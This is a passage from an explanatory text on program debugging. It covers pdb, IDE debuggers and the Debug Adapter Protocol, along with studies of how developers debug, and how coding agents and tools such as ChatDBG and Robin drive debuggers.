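-> def trimmed_mean(scores):
(Pdb) continue
2 judges, mean 8.5
1 judges, mean 9.0
> crash.py(2)trimmed_mean()
-> scores.remove(min(scores))
(Pdb) p scores
[9]
```

### Attaching to a running process

Until recently, pdb couldn't attach to a program that was already running. Some other Python tools could, by using GDB or a similar debugger to inject code into the process. Galindo Salgado, Wozniski and Stojanovic (2024) explain in *PEP 768* that this was dangerous because the injected code could run at any moment, including while the interpreter was allocating memory or clearing away unused objects, and could crash the process or leave it stuck.

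Since version 3.14, the Python interpreter can run a debugger's code itself when it is safe to do so. The debugger writes the path of a Python script into a reserved place in the process's memory and sets a flag. The interpreter already checks for pending work such as signals at safe points, so it finds the request there and runs the script, and the feature adds no overhead when no debugger is attaching. Any tool can use this through `sys.remote_exec`, and `python -m pdb -p 1234` uses it to open a pdb session in process 1234.

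The debugger and the target process need the same major and minor version of Python. On Linux, the debugger also needs the same kind of permission as GDB, and the Python documentation's *Remote debugging attachment protocol* page advises starting a container with `--cap-add=SYS_PTRACE` to grant it. A coding agent in a container usually can't change how the container was started. A process that is waiting for a network reply won't respond to the debugger until it runs another bytecode instruction or receives a signal, which is a nuisance because a program that seems stuck is a common reason to attach.

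Python 3.15, released on October 9, 2026, has a simpler tool for that case. The `dump` command in its new sampling profiler prints the call stack of every thread in a running process, according to the Python documentation's *What's new in Python 3.15*. It gives less detail than an interactive debugging session, but it takes one command and often shows where a program is stuck.

### What the command loop assumes

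pdb is a read-evaluate-print loop, meaning that it reads a command, carries it out, prints the result and waits for the next one. GDB's prompt works the same way. This design presumes a user for whom one more command is nearly free and who remembers what earlier commands showed. Most commands have one- or two-letter abbreviations, and pressing Enter on an empty line repeats the last one. At each pause pdb prints the position and a line of source code but no variables, since the user can always type `p`.

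Neither assumption fits an agent well. Starting pdb and entering the nine commands takes ten tool calls if the agent sends them one at a time. The agent has access to earlier output only because the scaffold sends it again with each call. With the invented values from the first section, the session uses 122,500 input tokens to find that a list lost an element. The short tracer above found the same answer in one call, but like the GDB script, it needed a suspect in advance.

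Like GDB, pdb also accepts commands in advance:

```
python -m pdb -c "break 2, len(scores) == 1" -c continue \
    -c "p scores" -c quit crash.py
```

This takes one call, but the agent can't react to what it finds along the way. ADI, an interface built for agents, instead traces one whole function call at a time.

To use pdb in a live session, an agent needs code that connects it to the debugger, as in debug-gym, which offers pdb to agents as a tool. That code has to solve several problems that a person typing commands barely notices.

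The most basic difficulty for an agent using pdb is recognising the end of a reply. pdb marks it only by printing `(Pdb)` and waiting. The debugged program writes to the same output stream, so it could print that text itself, and some commands replace the prompt with another one. The program also shares pdb's input, so if it calls `input()`, it may read the next debugger command as the answer.

`continue` is harder still, because it returns only when the program reaches a breakpoint or ends. A commenter in the discussion of *PEP 768* asked how two processes could stay synchronized if a breakpoint took five seconds to hit. The wrapper can't distinguish a slow program from one that will never stop, so it needs a time limit, after which it can send the interrupt signal that Ctrl-C produces and get the prompt back. A lack of output isn't a reliable sign that the program is stuck either. When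 Python's output goes to another program instead of a terminal, Python normally sends it in blocks, so a program that is printing steadily can look frozen. The `-u` option turns this buffering off.

Small input mistakes also have odd effects. An empty line repeats the last command, so a wrapper that sends an extra newline after `next` runs two lines instead of one. If pdb doesn't recognise the input as a command, it runs it as Python code in the program. Commands take precedence over variable names, so an agent that types `n` to see a variable called `n` will step to the next line.

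An agent can easily lose a pdb session. Many scaffolds run each shell command in a new process with nothing connected to its input. pdb treats the end of its input as `quit`, which aborts the program, so the agent sees only the first prompt. Even with a persistent terminal, a time limit or a crash in C code ends the session. pdb doesn't record execution, so the agent has to restart the program, set its breakpoints again and step to the same place.

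Finally, agents edit files while they debug, and pdb stores breakpoints by file and line number. Suppose the agent adds a one-line comment at the top of `report.py` and restarts the program. Line 6, where the agent set a breakpoint, used to be the call to `trimmed_mean` but is now `def report(scores):`. Python runs that line once, when it defines the function, so pdb pauses there before the program calls `report`, and `p scores` fails because the variable doesn't exist yet. If the agent edits the file without restarting, the paused process keeps running the old code. `break report` looks up the function's current position, which is safer than giving a line number, but the agent still has to clear the old breakpoint and set the new one after the edit.

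## IDE debuggers and how developers use them

An IDE debugger performs much the same operations as pdb or GDB, but the programmer uses mouse clicks and keyboard shortcuts instead of typed commands, and the program state appears on screen at every pause. Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's free editor, is a typical example. According to Microsoft's *Debug code with Visual Studio Code*, the programmer sets a breakpoint by clicking in the margin beside a line or pressing F9, and starts the program by pressing F5. At each pause, a VARIABLES pane lists the selected frame's variables, a CALL STACK pane lists the frames, and a WATCH pane evaluates expressions the programmer has entered. VS Code also has a console that works like the pdb prompt.

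With the judges' scores program, the programmer presses F9 on line 6, then F5, then F10 to step over the line. The VARIABLES pane shows `scores` as `[4, 8, 9]` before the step and `[8, 9]` after it, so the programmer needs only three key presses to see that the call on line 6 shortens the list. Doing the same in pdb takes five commands, two of which only print the list. The pane also always shows the current value, while pdb's `display` shows it only when the debugger detects a change, which it can miss.

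A breakpoint in VS Code can have a condition or a hit count, which makes it pause the program only after the program has reached the line a given number of times. A triggered breakpoint stays inactive until the program hits another breakpoint, which is useful when a function runs thousands of times during start-up and only fails later. A data breakpoint pauses the program when a variable changes, like a GDB watchpoint. Which of these work depends on the language's debugger.

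A logpoint prints a message and lets the program continue. The programmer can set logpoints with the message `scores: {scores}` on lines 6 and 7, and the console then shows the list before and after the call. This gives the output of print debugging without adding print statements that the programmer has to remove later. The editor also moves a breakpoint's marker when the programmer inserts a line above it, so stale line numbers cause less trouble than in pdb.

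### The Debug Adapter Protocol

The panes look the same for Python, C++ and Go, although the debuggers behind them are unrelated. IDE makers used to write a separate interface for each debugger. Microsoft's *Overview* of the Debug Adapter Protocol points out that the makers of each development tool had to repeat this work because every tool had its own programming interface. Connecting five editors to ten debuggers this way would take fifty integrations, while a shared protocol would require only fifteen pieces of software.

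The protocol involves three programs: an editor that isn't specific to any language, a debugger that controls the program being debugged, and a debug adapter between them. The adapter translates the editor's messages into the debugger's own commands and translates the results back. GDB doesn't need a separate adapter because it implements the protocol itself (its manual writes "Debugger Adapter Protocol"). The messages are JSON requests, responses to requests, and events, which the adapter sends when something happens in the program being debugged.

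A session on `report.py` goes like this:

1. The editor starts the adapter and sends `initialize`. The adapter returns a list of the optional features it supports, such as conditional breakpoints.
2. The editor sends `launch` with the program to run, or `attach` for a process that is already running. Each adapter defines its own parameters for these requests, as GDB's *Debugger Adapter Protocol* page explains, so developers often keep them in a project file called `launch.json`.
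3. The adapter sends an `initialized` event when it is ready for breakpoints. The editor sends a `setBreakpoints` request for each file that has any, then its other settings, and finally `configurationDone`.
4. The program runs to line 6, and the adapter sends a `stopped` event with the reason and the thread.
5. The editor requests `threads` and `stackTrace`, which fill the CALL STACK pane. For the selected frame it requests `scopes` (local variables, global variables and so on) and then `variables` for a scope.
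6. When the programmer presses F10, the editor sends `next`. The requests for stepping into and out of a function are `stepIn` and `stepOut`. Each step ends in another `stopped` event, and the editor repeats the requests in item 5.

The breakpoint request from item 3 looks like this, slightly shortened:

```json
{"seq": 3, "type": "request", "command": "setBreakpoints",
 "arguments": {"source": {"path": "/work/report.py"},
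               "breakpoints": [{"line": 6}]}}
```

The adapter's response gives the actual position of each breakpoint. If line 6 were blank, a debugger could move the breakpoint to the next statement. The editor would then update its display to match, as Microsoft's *The VS Code Debug Protocol* describes.

The Debug Adapter Protocol's events solve some of the problems of controlling pdb from a program. In the GDB example in Microsoft's *New home for the Debug Adapter Protocol* (2018), the editor sends a `continue` request and later receives a `stopped` event when the debugged program hits a breakpoint. The editor doesn't have to search the output for a prompt, and the debugged program's own output can arrive as separate events. If the debugged program never pauses, no `stopped` event arrives, so an agent's tool still needs a time limit.

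Each pause takes at least four requests, and more if the user opens a nested object. The editor sends them in a fraction of a second, so to a person the panes seem to update at once. An agent that had to issue each request as its own tool call would need at least four model calls per pause, so it makes sense for a debugger tool to combine them.

### Hypothesis, prediction and experiment

The panes show what is in memory, but the programmer has to decide what to look for. Andreas Zeller's textbook *Why Programs Fail* describes a way to do this that treats debugging as a scientific investigation. The programmer observes a failure, forms a hypothesis about its cause, and tests a prediction from that hypothesis with an experiment. If the prediction holds, they refine the hypothesis, and if the prediction fails, they replace it. When the hypothesis explains the failure and they can't refine it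 further, they have what Zeller calls a diagnosis.

He also separates three things that programmers tend to call a bug. The defect is the mistake in the code, the infection is the wrong program state it causes, and the failure is the wrong behaviour that someone notices. In `report.py`, the defect is on line 2, the infection is the shortened list, and the failure is the message "2 judges". Debugging means working back from the failure through the infected state to the defect.

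Applied to this program, the method might produce the following experiments:

| Hypothesis | Prediction | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `report` receives a list that is already too short | `scores` has two items before line 6 runs | Pause at line 6 | It has three, so reject |
| The call on line 6 shortens the list | `scores` goes from three items to two | Step over line 6 | It does, so refine |
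| `remove` on line 2 changes the caller's list | If line 2 works on a copy, `scores` keeps three items | Edit line 2, rerun and pause at line 7 | It does, so this is the diagnosis |

The last prediction is about the list rather than the printed message because the bad repair from the first section, which prints `len(scores) + 1`, would also produce "3 judges". The debugger helps with the experiment column, but the programmer has to fill in the columns to its left. Zeller recommends logging hypotheses and results, since people otherwise forget what they have already ruled out and test it again.

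In practice, programmers are often less orderly. *Studying the Advancement in Debugging Practice of Professional Software Developers* (Siegmund, Perscheid and colleagues, 2014) describes an early experiment that found a looser cycle, in which programmers choose a tactic, look for a clue, and form a hypothesis if they find one. The programmers who used a debugger in that experiment took longer. The experimenters didn't attribute this to the debugger, because people had used it only for bugs they couldn't solve without it, and because the programs were short and simple. Any study that lets people choose when to use a debugger has this problem, since they use it on the harder bugs.

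### How often developers use the debugger

Programmers also use debuggers less than one might expect. Beller, Spruit and colleagues studied this in *On the Dichotomy of Debugging Behavior Among Programmers* (2018). Their preprint, *How developers debug*, describes an online survey of 176 developers, recordings of how 458 developers used the debugger in their IDE, and interviews with debugging experts and ordinary users. They made the recordings with WatchDog 2.0, a plugin they wrote for Eclipse and IntelliJ, two IDEs that Java programmers commonly use.

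Spruit's thesis on the same research, *What Programmers Know About Debugging And How They Use Their IDE Debuggers*, reports that the vast majority of survey respondents said they used the IDE debugger. But the recordings showed less use than the researchers had expected. They concluded that print debugging remains workable for many programmers, and that few know or use a debugger's advanced features. Those features, such as conditional breakpoints and watchpoints, are the main difference between a debugger and a print statement.

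Part of the gap could arise because people who answer a survey about debugging are probably more interested in it than average, and they may report what they think they ought to do. But the plugin misses debugging outside the IDE, such as in a terminal session with GDB. Still, recorded behaviour is better evidence of habits than a questionnaire.

Spruit also found that programming experience and the amount of testing developers did had little effect on how long they spent debugging. Lack of instruction may be one reason developers make little use of advanced features. *Theory of Troubleshooting* (2026), a study of how developers experience confusion, notes that the Beller results agree with earlier work by Perscheid, in which developers had little or no education in debugging and were slow to adopt advanced tools.

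Developers also use print debugging for its advantages, not only because they lack training with debuggers. It works in every language and on remote machines, needs no setup, and leaves a record of the whole run that the programmer can read in order, whereas a debugger shows one moment at a time. Coding agents can also use either method, and in controlled tests they mostly prefer running code to stepping through it.

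### Do ranked lists of suspicious lines help?

Researchers have long tried to spare programmers the search altogether by computing where the bug probably is. One family of techniques compares the lines that failing tests execute with the lines that passing tests execute. In Tarantula, a well-known technique from 2002, the suspiciousness of a line is

*f* / (*f* + *p*)

where *f* is the share of failing tests that execute the line and *p* is the share of passing tests that do. A line that only failing tests reach scores 1, and a line that every test reaches scores 0.5. The tool then gives the programmer a list with the most suspicious lines at the top.

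`report.py` shows how this can go wrong. Suppose one test checks that `report([4, 8, 9])` returns "3 judges, mean 8.5" and fails, while another checks that `trimmed_mean([4, 8, 9])` returns 8.5 and passes. Lines 6 and 7 run only in the failing test and score 1. Line 2, which contains the defect, runs in both and scores 0.5. A programmer who trusts the list will start in `report`, where the obvious change is the bad repair.

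Researchers usually judged such techniques by how high the faulty line came in the list, assuming that a programmer would read from the top and recognise the fault on sight. Parnin and Orso tested this assumption in *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (2011) with 34 graduate students from software engineering courses at Georgia Tech, some with years of industry experience and some with very little. Each student had to find and fix two bugs, one that made the squares rotate abnormally in a 2,403-line Tetris game and one in NanoXML, a 4,408-line library for reading XML files. The experimenters chose Tetris because players can easily match what they see to the code, and NanoXML because most programmers are not familiar with parsing. They compared the students' performance with the ranking tool and with the standard debugging tools in Eclipse.

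The experimenters expected the tool to make people faster, to help more on the harder task, and to help more when the faulty line was higher in its list of suspect lines. The results were mostly disappointing. More experienced participants found the easier bug faster with the tool, but it didn't help them with the harder one. Most participants searched the list for lines that fitted their own idea of the fault rather than going through it in order, which is closer to Zeller's method than to how the tool's designers expected people to work. Even when the experimenters moved the faulty line up the list, participants didn't consider the tool more effective than ordinary debugging.

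Of the people who looked at the right line, nine out of ten carried on for another ten minutes on average before they stopped and gave a diagnosis, so seeing the line was not enough to recognise it as the cause. Parnin and Orso suggest that people also need to know the program state when the line ran and what ran before it, and the tool provides neither, so they have to rerun the program. A debugger does show the state, which is a fairly strong argument for treating bug localisation and bug understanding as separate problems.

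The experiment was small, though, and tested students rather than professionals on two bugs, using a technique that was already nine years old. The participants also hadn't written the code, and people who know a program well may recognise a faulty line sooner. Xie and colleagues later repeated the comparison with 17 debugging tasks and concluded that a ranking tool can make programmers worse at detecting faults because it interferes with their own reasoning.

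Whyline is a research tool that lets the user of a graphical program click on something in its window and select a question, such as why a rectangle is blue. Whyline then finds the statements responsible, and the user can ask further questions about those. Parnin and Orso report that in a study with 20 people and two real bugs in ArgoUML, a program of 150,000 lines, the Whyline users finished twice as fast as those who had only a traditional debugger. Whyline seems to help because it answers questions the programmer already has. ChatDBG applies a similar idea with a language model.

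### What agents can do in commercial IDEs

IDE makers have started to let agents run these experiments, but they differ a lot in how much of the debugger an agent can control. The table shows how much control each allows as of late 2026, according to the makers' own documentation.

| Product | Breakpoints | Stepping | Variables | What the user approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Studio, Debugger Agent | Sets them | Not documented | Reads them at a breakpoint | The fix, terminal commands, and tools that aren't built in |
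| IntelliJ IDEA 2026.2 | Sets and removes them | Yes | Reads and changes them | The connection, then shell commands and run configurations |
| VS Code, built-in agent tools | None documented | None documented | Uses values that the user supplies | Depends on the permission level |
| VS Code with the DebugMCP add-on | Sets and removes them | Yes | Reads the ones it names | Depends on the agent's settings |

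Visual Studio is Microsoft's larger IDE, separate from VS Code. Its older AI features help a developer who is doing the debugging. Microsoft's *Debug your app with GitHub Copilot in Visual Studio* describes how the developer pauses the program, presses an "Ask Copilot" button on an exception or a variable, and gets an explanation and sometimes a fix to accept. Copilot can also suggest breakpoint conditions.

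The Debugger Agent automates more of the debugging. In Microsoft's *Debugging, but Without the Drama* (December 2025), it read a failing test and the recent changes, guessed at a fix, applied it, ran the test and tried again. This loop relies on test output, so an agent with a shell can run it without an IDE. Microsoft's *Stop Hunting Bugs* (April 2026) describes something closer to Zeller's method. The agent proposes a root cause and sets breakpoints to test it. The developer then triggers the bug by hand, and the agent reads the variables and call stack at each breakpoint to confirm or rule out the hypothesis. If the developer approves the proposed fix, the agent applies it and reruns the session.

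That workflow depends on a person who can reproduce the bug. Microsoft's *The Visual Studio Debugger Agentic Workflow Gets a Test-Driven Upgrade* (2026) describes an August update that lets the agent write or find a test that fails for the reported reason and debug through that test instead. The project must already have test infrastructure. The developer can edit the test and still has to approve the fix, which matters because a test that captures the wrong behaviour would lead the agent to the wrong cause. Neither announcement mentions stepping or gives a success rate. One commenter on the April post suspected that the demonstration showed the one attempt in ten that works.

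JetBrains gives agents the most complete control. Its IDEs include an MCP server, and JetBrains' *Agentic debugging* lists thirteen debugger tools that agents such as Claude, Codex and JetBrains' own Junie can use through the server in IntelliJ IDEA. With these tools, an agent can start a session, set breakpoints, step, run to a given line, read threads and call stacks, evaluate expressions and change variables. The agent uses the IDE's normal debugger, so the developer can watch the session in the usual window and take over at any point. RubyMine, JetBrains' Ruby IDE, offers similar control.

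The details in JetBrains' *MCP Server* page address several of the difficulties that an agent has with pdb:

- When a step ends in a pause, the result includes the variables of the current frame, so the agent doesn't need another call to read them.
- Resuming and waiting for a pause are separate actions, and each has a time limit.
- After setting a breakpoint, the agent gets back the text of the line where it landed, and can notice that an edit has shifted the code.
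- The IDE records whether the user or the agent set each breakpoint, and by default the agent removes only its own.

These tools use tokens even when the agent isn't debugging, because their descriptions are part of every prompt. Version 2026.2 therefore added a "router mode", which replaces them with a single general tool and a set of instructions that the agent loads only when it needs the debugger. This should also keep the prompt cache intact, because the list of tools stays the same throughout.

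The developer first has to enable the MCP server in a dialog that explains what access other applications will get. The IDE still asks for confirmation before an agent runs a shell command or a run configuration (a saved way of starting the program). JetBrains' "brave mode" setting turns these prompts off.

VS Code has the most widely used of the interfaces described above, but its own agent appears to have no direct access to the debugger. Microsoft's *Use tools with agents* covers tools for the terminal, the browser and desktop applications, and in the browser an agent can read page content and console errors. In April, GitHub (2026) announced breakpoints and stepping for pages in VS Code's built-in browser, under a heading about agents, but the later documentation doesn't list them among the things an agent can do there. In Microsoft's *Tutorial* on fixing a bug with an agent, the agent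 runs the tests and traces the code. If the bug depends on runtime state, the developer uses the debugger and pastes the stack trace or variable values into the prompt, which has a line for "Debugger findings".

In VS Code, the permission level determines which agent actions need the developer's approval. At the cautious level, the agent asks before some tool calls but can save file edits without asking each time, according to Microsoft's *AI features cheat sheet*. The developer reviews the edits afterwards and can undo them, but this doesn't reverse terminal commands. In "Autopilot", the agent approves its own actions until the task is complete.

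DebugMCP, an extension that Microsoft employees maintain, lets an agent in VS Code or another tool that supports MCP use the ordinary debugger operations. A newer command-line version connects directly to debug adapters, without an editor. Microsoft's *DebugMCP* page shows that one tool in the November 2025 version could return every variable in scope. According to Glama's *DebugMCP* page, which has a more recent copy of the documentation, the extension now hides values that look like passwords or keys, and the agent has to request variables by name, up to 50 at a time, which probably saves tokens.

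The extension doesn't require a password, so by default it accepts connections only from programs on the same machine. Its documentation recommends approving all its tools automatically, since a prompt at every step would make debugging tedious. That includes the tool for evaluating expressions, so an expression that deletes a file could run without anyone seeing it first.

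## ChatDBG: a debugger that answers a developer's questions

IDE debuggers, GDB and pdb all accept commands about lines, frames and variables, but a programmer usually starts with a question about what the program did. To choose a breakpoint that will help answer "why is this list empty?", they have to guess which code is responsible. Ko and Myers, in *Extracting and Answering Why and Why Not Questions about Java Program Output* (2010), report that developers' first guesses in their studies were wrong almost 90% of the time. Their tool, the Whyline, lets the programmer pick the question from a menu. The more recent ChatDBG accepts a question in the programmer's own words and passes it to a language model that can run debugger commands.

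### The Whyline

Ko and Myers built the first Whyline for Alice, a system for programming animated 3D worlds. They had watched people use Alice and found that 68% of the questions people asked were about why something *didn't* happen. A breakpoint helps little with such questions, because it pauses only at code that runs.

*Designing the Whyline* (Ko and Myers, 2004) describes a participant, called Ellen, who was making a Pac-Man game. She expected Pac to shrink when the ghost touched him, but he didn't. She pressed a "why" button and chose "why didn't Pac resize .5?" from a menu that the Whyline built from the program's code. The Whyline drew a timeline with the condition that had blocked the resizing and the events that set its values. Pac had already eaten the big dot, which stops the ghost from chasing him. There was no bug to fix, and without the timeline Ellen might have spent a long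 time looking for one.

The Whyline produces these timelines by recording every change and use of an object's properties while the program runs. For a "why did" question, it works back from the event to the conditions and values that led to it. For a "why didn't" question, it finds the code that would have caused the event and looks for what stopped the program from reaching it.

Five master's students had 90 minutes to build a Pac-Man game with the Whyline, and four had done the same without it in an earlier study. Six bugs came up in both groups, and the Whyline users found their causes 7.8 times faster on average. One bug took 330 seconds without the Whyline and 38 with it. The Whyline users also completed an average of 3.2 of the game's six features, against 2.25 for the others. These results are encouraging but weak evidence for the Whyline, because the groups were tiny and Ko and Myers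 kept improving the interface between sessions.

The Java version analyses a recording after the program has ended. As Java loads each part of the program, the Whyline inserts instructions that log assignments, method calls and branches. The developer opens the recording, drags a slider to the moment when something went wrong, clicks on the faulty output and picks a question. In a 500-line painting program, a stroke came out in the wrong colour. Asking why the stroke had that colour led back to the code that created the colour, which read the green slider instead of the blue one. Nine people using the Whyline found this bug in a median of 4 minutes, compared with 10 minutes for 18 experienced Java developers using ordinary tools.

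*Finding Causes of Program Output with the Java Whyline* (Ko and Myers, 2009) describes the ArgoUML experiment that Parnin and Orso cite. Ten people used the Whyline, and ten used a breakpoint debugger with the same interface. Everyone had 30 minutes per bug, and nobody could edit the code. All ten Whyline users found how to remove an unwanted checkbox, compared with three of the breakpoint debugger users, and the Whyline users were twice as fast. The other bug, a list that left out classes with the same name, was much harder. Four Whyline users and no breakpoint debugger users solved it, but the two groups did not differ in speed.

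Ko and Myers measured that recording slowed interactive programs by a factor of 2 to 8 and programs such as compilers by a factor of 10 to 20, and recordings of more than a few minutes were impractical. The Whyline also has no information about what the program is supposed to do. In the ArgoUML experiment it helped people find the faulty method, but often didn't help them understand what was wrong with it. ChatDBG uses a language model, which can often guess the intended behaviour from the names in the code and from general knowledge.

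### One question to ChatDBG

*ChatDBG* (Levin, van Kempen and colleagues, 2025) describes an extension to existing debuggers. The usual commands still work, and any other text goes to a language model. The most complete versions are for pdb and LLDB, a C and C++ debugger from the LLVM compiler project, and the GDB version has some of the features.

This invented program should print the highest score:

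```python
# ranking.py
1  def ranked(scores):
2      return scores.sort(reverse=True)

# winner.py
1  from ranking import ranked
2
3  def winner(scores):
4      x = ranked(scores)
5      return x[0]
6
7  print(winner([4, 9, 8]))
```

It crashes on line 5 of `winner.py` with "TypeError: 'NoneType' object is not subscriptable" (`None` is Python's null value). The developer runs it again with `chatdbg winner.py`, and the debugger opens at the crash, as pdb does in post-mortem mode. They type `p x`, and pdb prints `None`. They then type `why is x null?`. Plain pdb would report a syntax error, but ChatDBG puts it in a prompt with the following parts:

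- **Instructions.** These list the commands that the model can use and ask it to explain how each relevant variable got its value, back to the root cause. The answer has to end with a fix or, if the model hasn't found the cause, one to three suggestions for further debugging.
- **An "enriched" stack trace.** For each frame of the developer's own code, it contains at least ten lines of source and the type and value of each variable. ChatDBG leaves out library frames and shortens long lists and deeply nested objects.
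- **The program's inputs.** These are its command-line arguments and standard input, if the debugger has them.
- **The error.** If the program failed an assertion, ChatDBG also instructs the model to assume that the assertion is correct, so that it looks elsewhere for the cause.
- **The history.** This contains the commands the developer has typed and their output, here `p x` and `None`.
- **The question.**

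The enriched stack trace would look roughly like this, with fewer lines of source than ChatDBG includes:

```
winner.py(7)<module>()
      5      return x[0]
      6
----> 7  print(winner([4, 9, 8]))

> winner.py(5)winner()
      3  def winner(scores):
      4      x = ranked(scores)
----> 5      return x[0]
  Variables in this frame:
    scores: list = [9, 8, 4]
    x: NoneType = None
```

The trace contains the null value but not the code that produced it. `ranked` returned before the crash, so it has no frame, and its source is in the other file. The model can call two functions to get that code. `debug` runs a pdb command, and `info` returns the source code or documentation for a name. The instructions require the model to call `info` for each name in the code leading up to the error, except names from common libraries, so it should call `info` for `ranked`. ChatDBG runs the command,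 prints it and its output on the developer's screen, and sends the output to the model.

Those two lines of source are enough to explain the crash. `sort` rearranges the list in place and returns `None`. The trace fits this, because the program passed in `[4, 9, 8]` and `scores` is now `[9, 8, 4]`. The model would probably suggest `return sorted(scores, reverse=True)`, which returns a new list. After the model answers, the developer gets the prompt back and can type a pdb command or another question. The next message to the model adds only the new question and any commands the developer ran since the last answer.

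The model therefore controls the debugger only while it is working on an answer. In C and C++, it issues LLDB commands in the same way. It can also use `code` to print the source around a given line and `definition` to find where a name on that line is defined. In Jupyter notebooks, where the user can run blocks of Python code in any order, a `slice` command returns the earlier blocks that affected a variable.

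The Whyline could trace a null value back to its origin, but ChatDBG has no recording of the program's execution. To answer "Why is x null?", its model has to work out where the null came from using the state at the crash and the source code. This is easy in `winner.py` but much harder if the program lost the value several functions earlier. Levin and colleagues found that ChatDBG did worse when the cause was further from the visible error, and they suggest connecting it to a time-travel debugger such as rr.

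### Restricting the model's commands

pdb's `p` command evaluates any Python expression, so the `debug` function can do much more than read variables. For example, `p __import__('os').remove('scores.csv')` deletes a file. ChatDBG therefore checks each of the model's commands before running it. In Python, every function that the command calls has to be on a list of permitted functions, which the user can change. In C and C++, it is harder to tell where a function comes from and the languages allow more, so ChatDBG rejects any command that calls a function. The `--unsafe` option turns the checks off, and Levin and colleagues intend it for isolated machines.

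These rules also block some harmless commands, such as `print scores.size()`, which gets the length of a list in a C++ program. Because the command calls a function, the model has to work out the length from the list's internal fields instead.

The checks also don't cover everything, so they are useful against careless commands but are not a sandbox. GDB and LLDB can change a variable without a function call, using a command such as `print panel[1].score = 0`, and Levin and colleagues describe no check for assignments. This does little harm after a crash, because the program usually won't continue, but a program paused at a breakpoint will resume with the altered value. In Python, reading an attribute can also run code if the class defines it that way.

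ChatDBG doesn't edit source files either. It displays the proposed fix, and the developer decides whether to use it.

### Results on Python programs

Levin and colleagues checked whether ChatDBG's answers were right but didn't run a user study. Their results date from 2024 and come from gpt-4-1106-preview, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in November 2023. Current models are much stronger, so the differences between the variants are more informative than the success rates.

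The Python test set had 22 bugs that students had made in their work for two introductory courses. Eight were in short scripts and fourteen in Jupyter notebooks, and the longest program had 181 lines. The programs were unpublished, so the model couldn't have memorised the fixes. Ten bugs crashed the program. The other twelve produced a wrong result, and the experimenters added assertions that failed when this happened. They ran each variant ten times on each bug, and counted a run as a success only if the answer explained the bug accurately and gave a fix that the developer could apply. They judged the answers by hand, using criteria they had set in advance.

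The simplest variant was much like pasting an error message into a chat window. The model received an ordinary stack trace and the question "why?", and it couldn't run any commands. Another variant used the enriched stack trace, which helped a little, mostly with crashes. When the model could also run debugger commands, it succeeded in 57% of runs, nearly twice the rate for the enriched trace alone. A more specific question, such as why a function wasn't returning 3, raised the rate to 67%, and a follow-up message raised it to 85%.

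The first question and answer used about 10,000 tokens on average, cost about $0.12 and took 25 seconds. A follow-up added about the same cost.

The jump to 57% is weaker evidence for giving a model a debugger than it looks, because some of the gain, perhaps most of it, came from source code, which a coding agent can get by opening the file. The model ran up to 12 commands per question, and the most common were `info`, `slice` and `p`. Of these, only `p` mainly prints values, while `info` and `slice` mostly return source code. In the notebooks, the model's access to commands rarely helped unless `slice` was one of them. Levin and colleagues didn't test a variant with `info` and `slice` but no `p`, which would have helped to separate the effect of source code from that of program state.

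The follow-up message was the same for every bug. It asked the model to continue its reasoning and provide a fix, without indicating whether the first answer was right. Levin and colleagues suspect that limits on response length kept the model from finishing its reasoning in one go. If so, the follow-up helped mainly by giving the model more room to work, which a current agent already has because it can keep making calls.

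### Results on C and C++ programs

The C and C++ programs were real applications of 700 to 58,900 lines, with eight known bugs: four buffer overflows, a null pointer, a division by zero, an assertion failure and a recursion that ran out of stack space. The experimenters used LLDB and ran each program ten times. Some programs didn't crash by themselves, so the experimenters used AddressSanitizer, which stops a program when it accesses memory incorrectly.

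ChatDBG explained the crash correctly in nearly every run. Its fix addressed the root cause in 36% of runs, and in another 55% it stopped the crash without addressing the cause. On average, an answer took 27 seconds and cost $0.06.

For buffer overflows, ChatDBG tended to replace `strcpy` with `strncpy`, which copies a limited number of characters. In `panel.c`, the judges program from the GDB section, a length limit would protect the pointer next to the name but silently shorten "Wojciechowska". Levin and colleagues counted a fix like this as treating only the immediate cause. They counted a fix as treating the root cause only if the program checked the length and warned the user or exited, or in one case made room for the whole text.

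These bugs and their fixes are public, so the model may have seen some of them in training, and the 36% may overstate how well it would do on new bugs.

### Robin, which asks the developer to use the debugger

*Let's Fix this Together* (Bajpai, Chopra and colleagues, 2024) presents a different kind of debugging assistant, Robin, which was built for Visual Studio and later became part of GitHub Copilot Chat. Robin collects the exception, the call stack, the local variables and the relevant code once, at the start. A language model then judges whether this is enough to identify the cause. If so, Robin explains the bug and proposes a fix. Otherwise, it asks the developer for more information, often explaining how to get it, such as where to set a breakpoint and which variable to check. It also suggests two replies that the developer can click instead of typing.

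The developer runs the debugger and the model decides what to look for, which is roughly the reverse of ordinary debugging. Bajpai and colleagues chose this design because they thought that full automation would be slow and expensive, and that developers wouldn't be able to see what the assistant was doing.

They worked at Microsoft and tested Robin with 16 developers there, who had between 1 and 21 years of experience. Each developer worked on one bug with Robin and another with the existing Copilot Chat, with a time limit for each bug. Both assistants used GPT-4 and could see the exception, the call stack and the local variables, so the main difference was how they conducted the conversation.

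The bugs came from open-source projects. In the serialization bug, a program failed to read back some data because the serialized text was empty. The mistake was in the method that wrote the text. That method had already returned, so it wasn't on the call stack, much like `ranked` in the example above. The overflow bug was several calls deep, in code that handled the lowest possible value of an integer. The times in the table include both the minutes spent with the assistant and those spent working alone.

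| Bug | Assistant | Found the faulty method | Fixed the bug | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serialization | Robin | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 11.0 min |
| Serialization | Copilot Chat | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 14.3 min |
| Overflow | Robin | 7 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 13.7 min |
| Overflow | Copilot Chat | 2 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 23.1 min |

Developers fixed the bug in 14 of 16 cases with Robin and 4 of 16 with Copilot Chat. The difference is large even for a small study, but two bugs are too few to generalise from. The developers hadn't written the code, so they may have needed more guidance than they would with their own programs.

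Levin and colleagues consider Robin roughly equivalent to their enriched-stack variant, because Robin's model can't fetch anything else by itself. But Robin's design relies on someone answering the model's questions, and nobody answered them in that variant. No experiment has compared ChatDBG and Robin directly.

Some participants wanted more automation. One with 21 years of experience asked why Robin didn't carry out the next step itself if it had already identified one. ChatDBG reads program state itself, and Microsoft's newer Debugger Agent sets its own breakpoints. Beginners were more likely to value Robin's instructions, and some said they had learned to use the debugger from them.

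### What the developer contributes

With ChatDBG, the developer no longer has to choose which variables to print, but still has to say what the program should have done. In the Python experiment, more specific questions, which stated the expected result without hinting at the cause, raised the success rate by ten percentage points. In systems such as InspectCoder and Debug2Fix, another agent asks the questions and has to get the expected behaviour from a test or a bug report.

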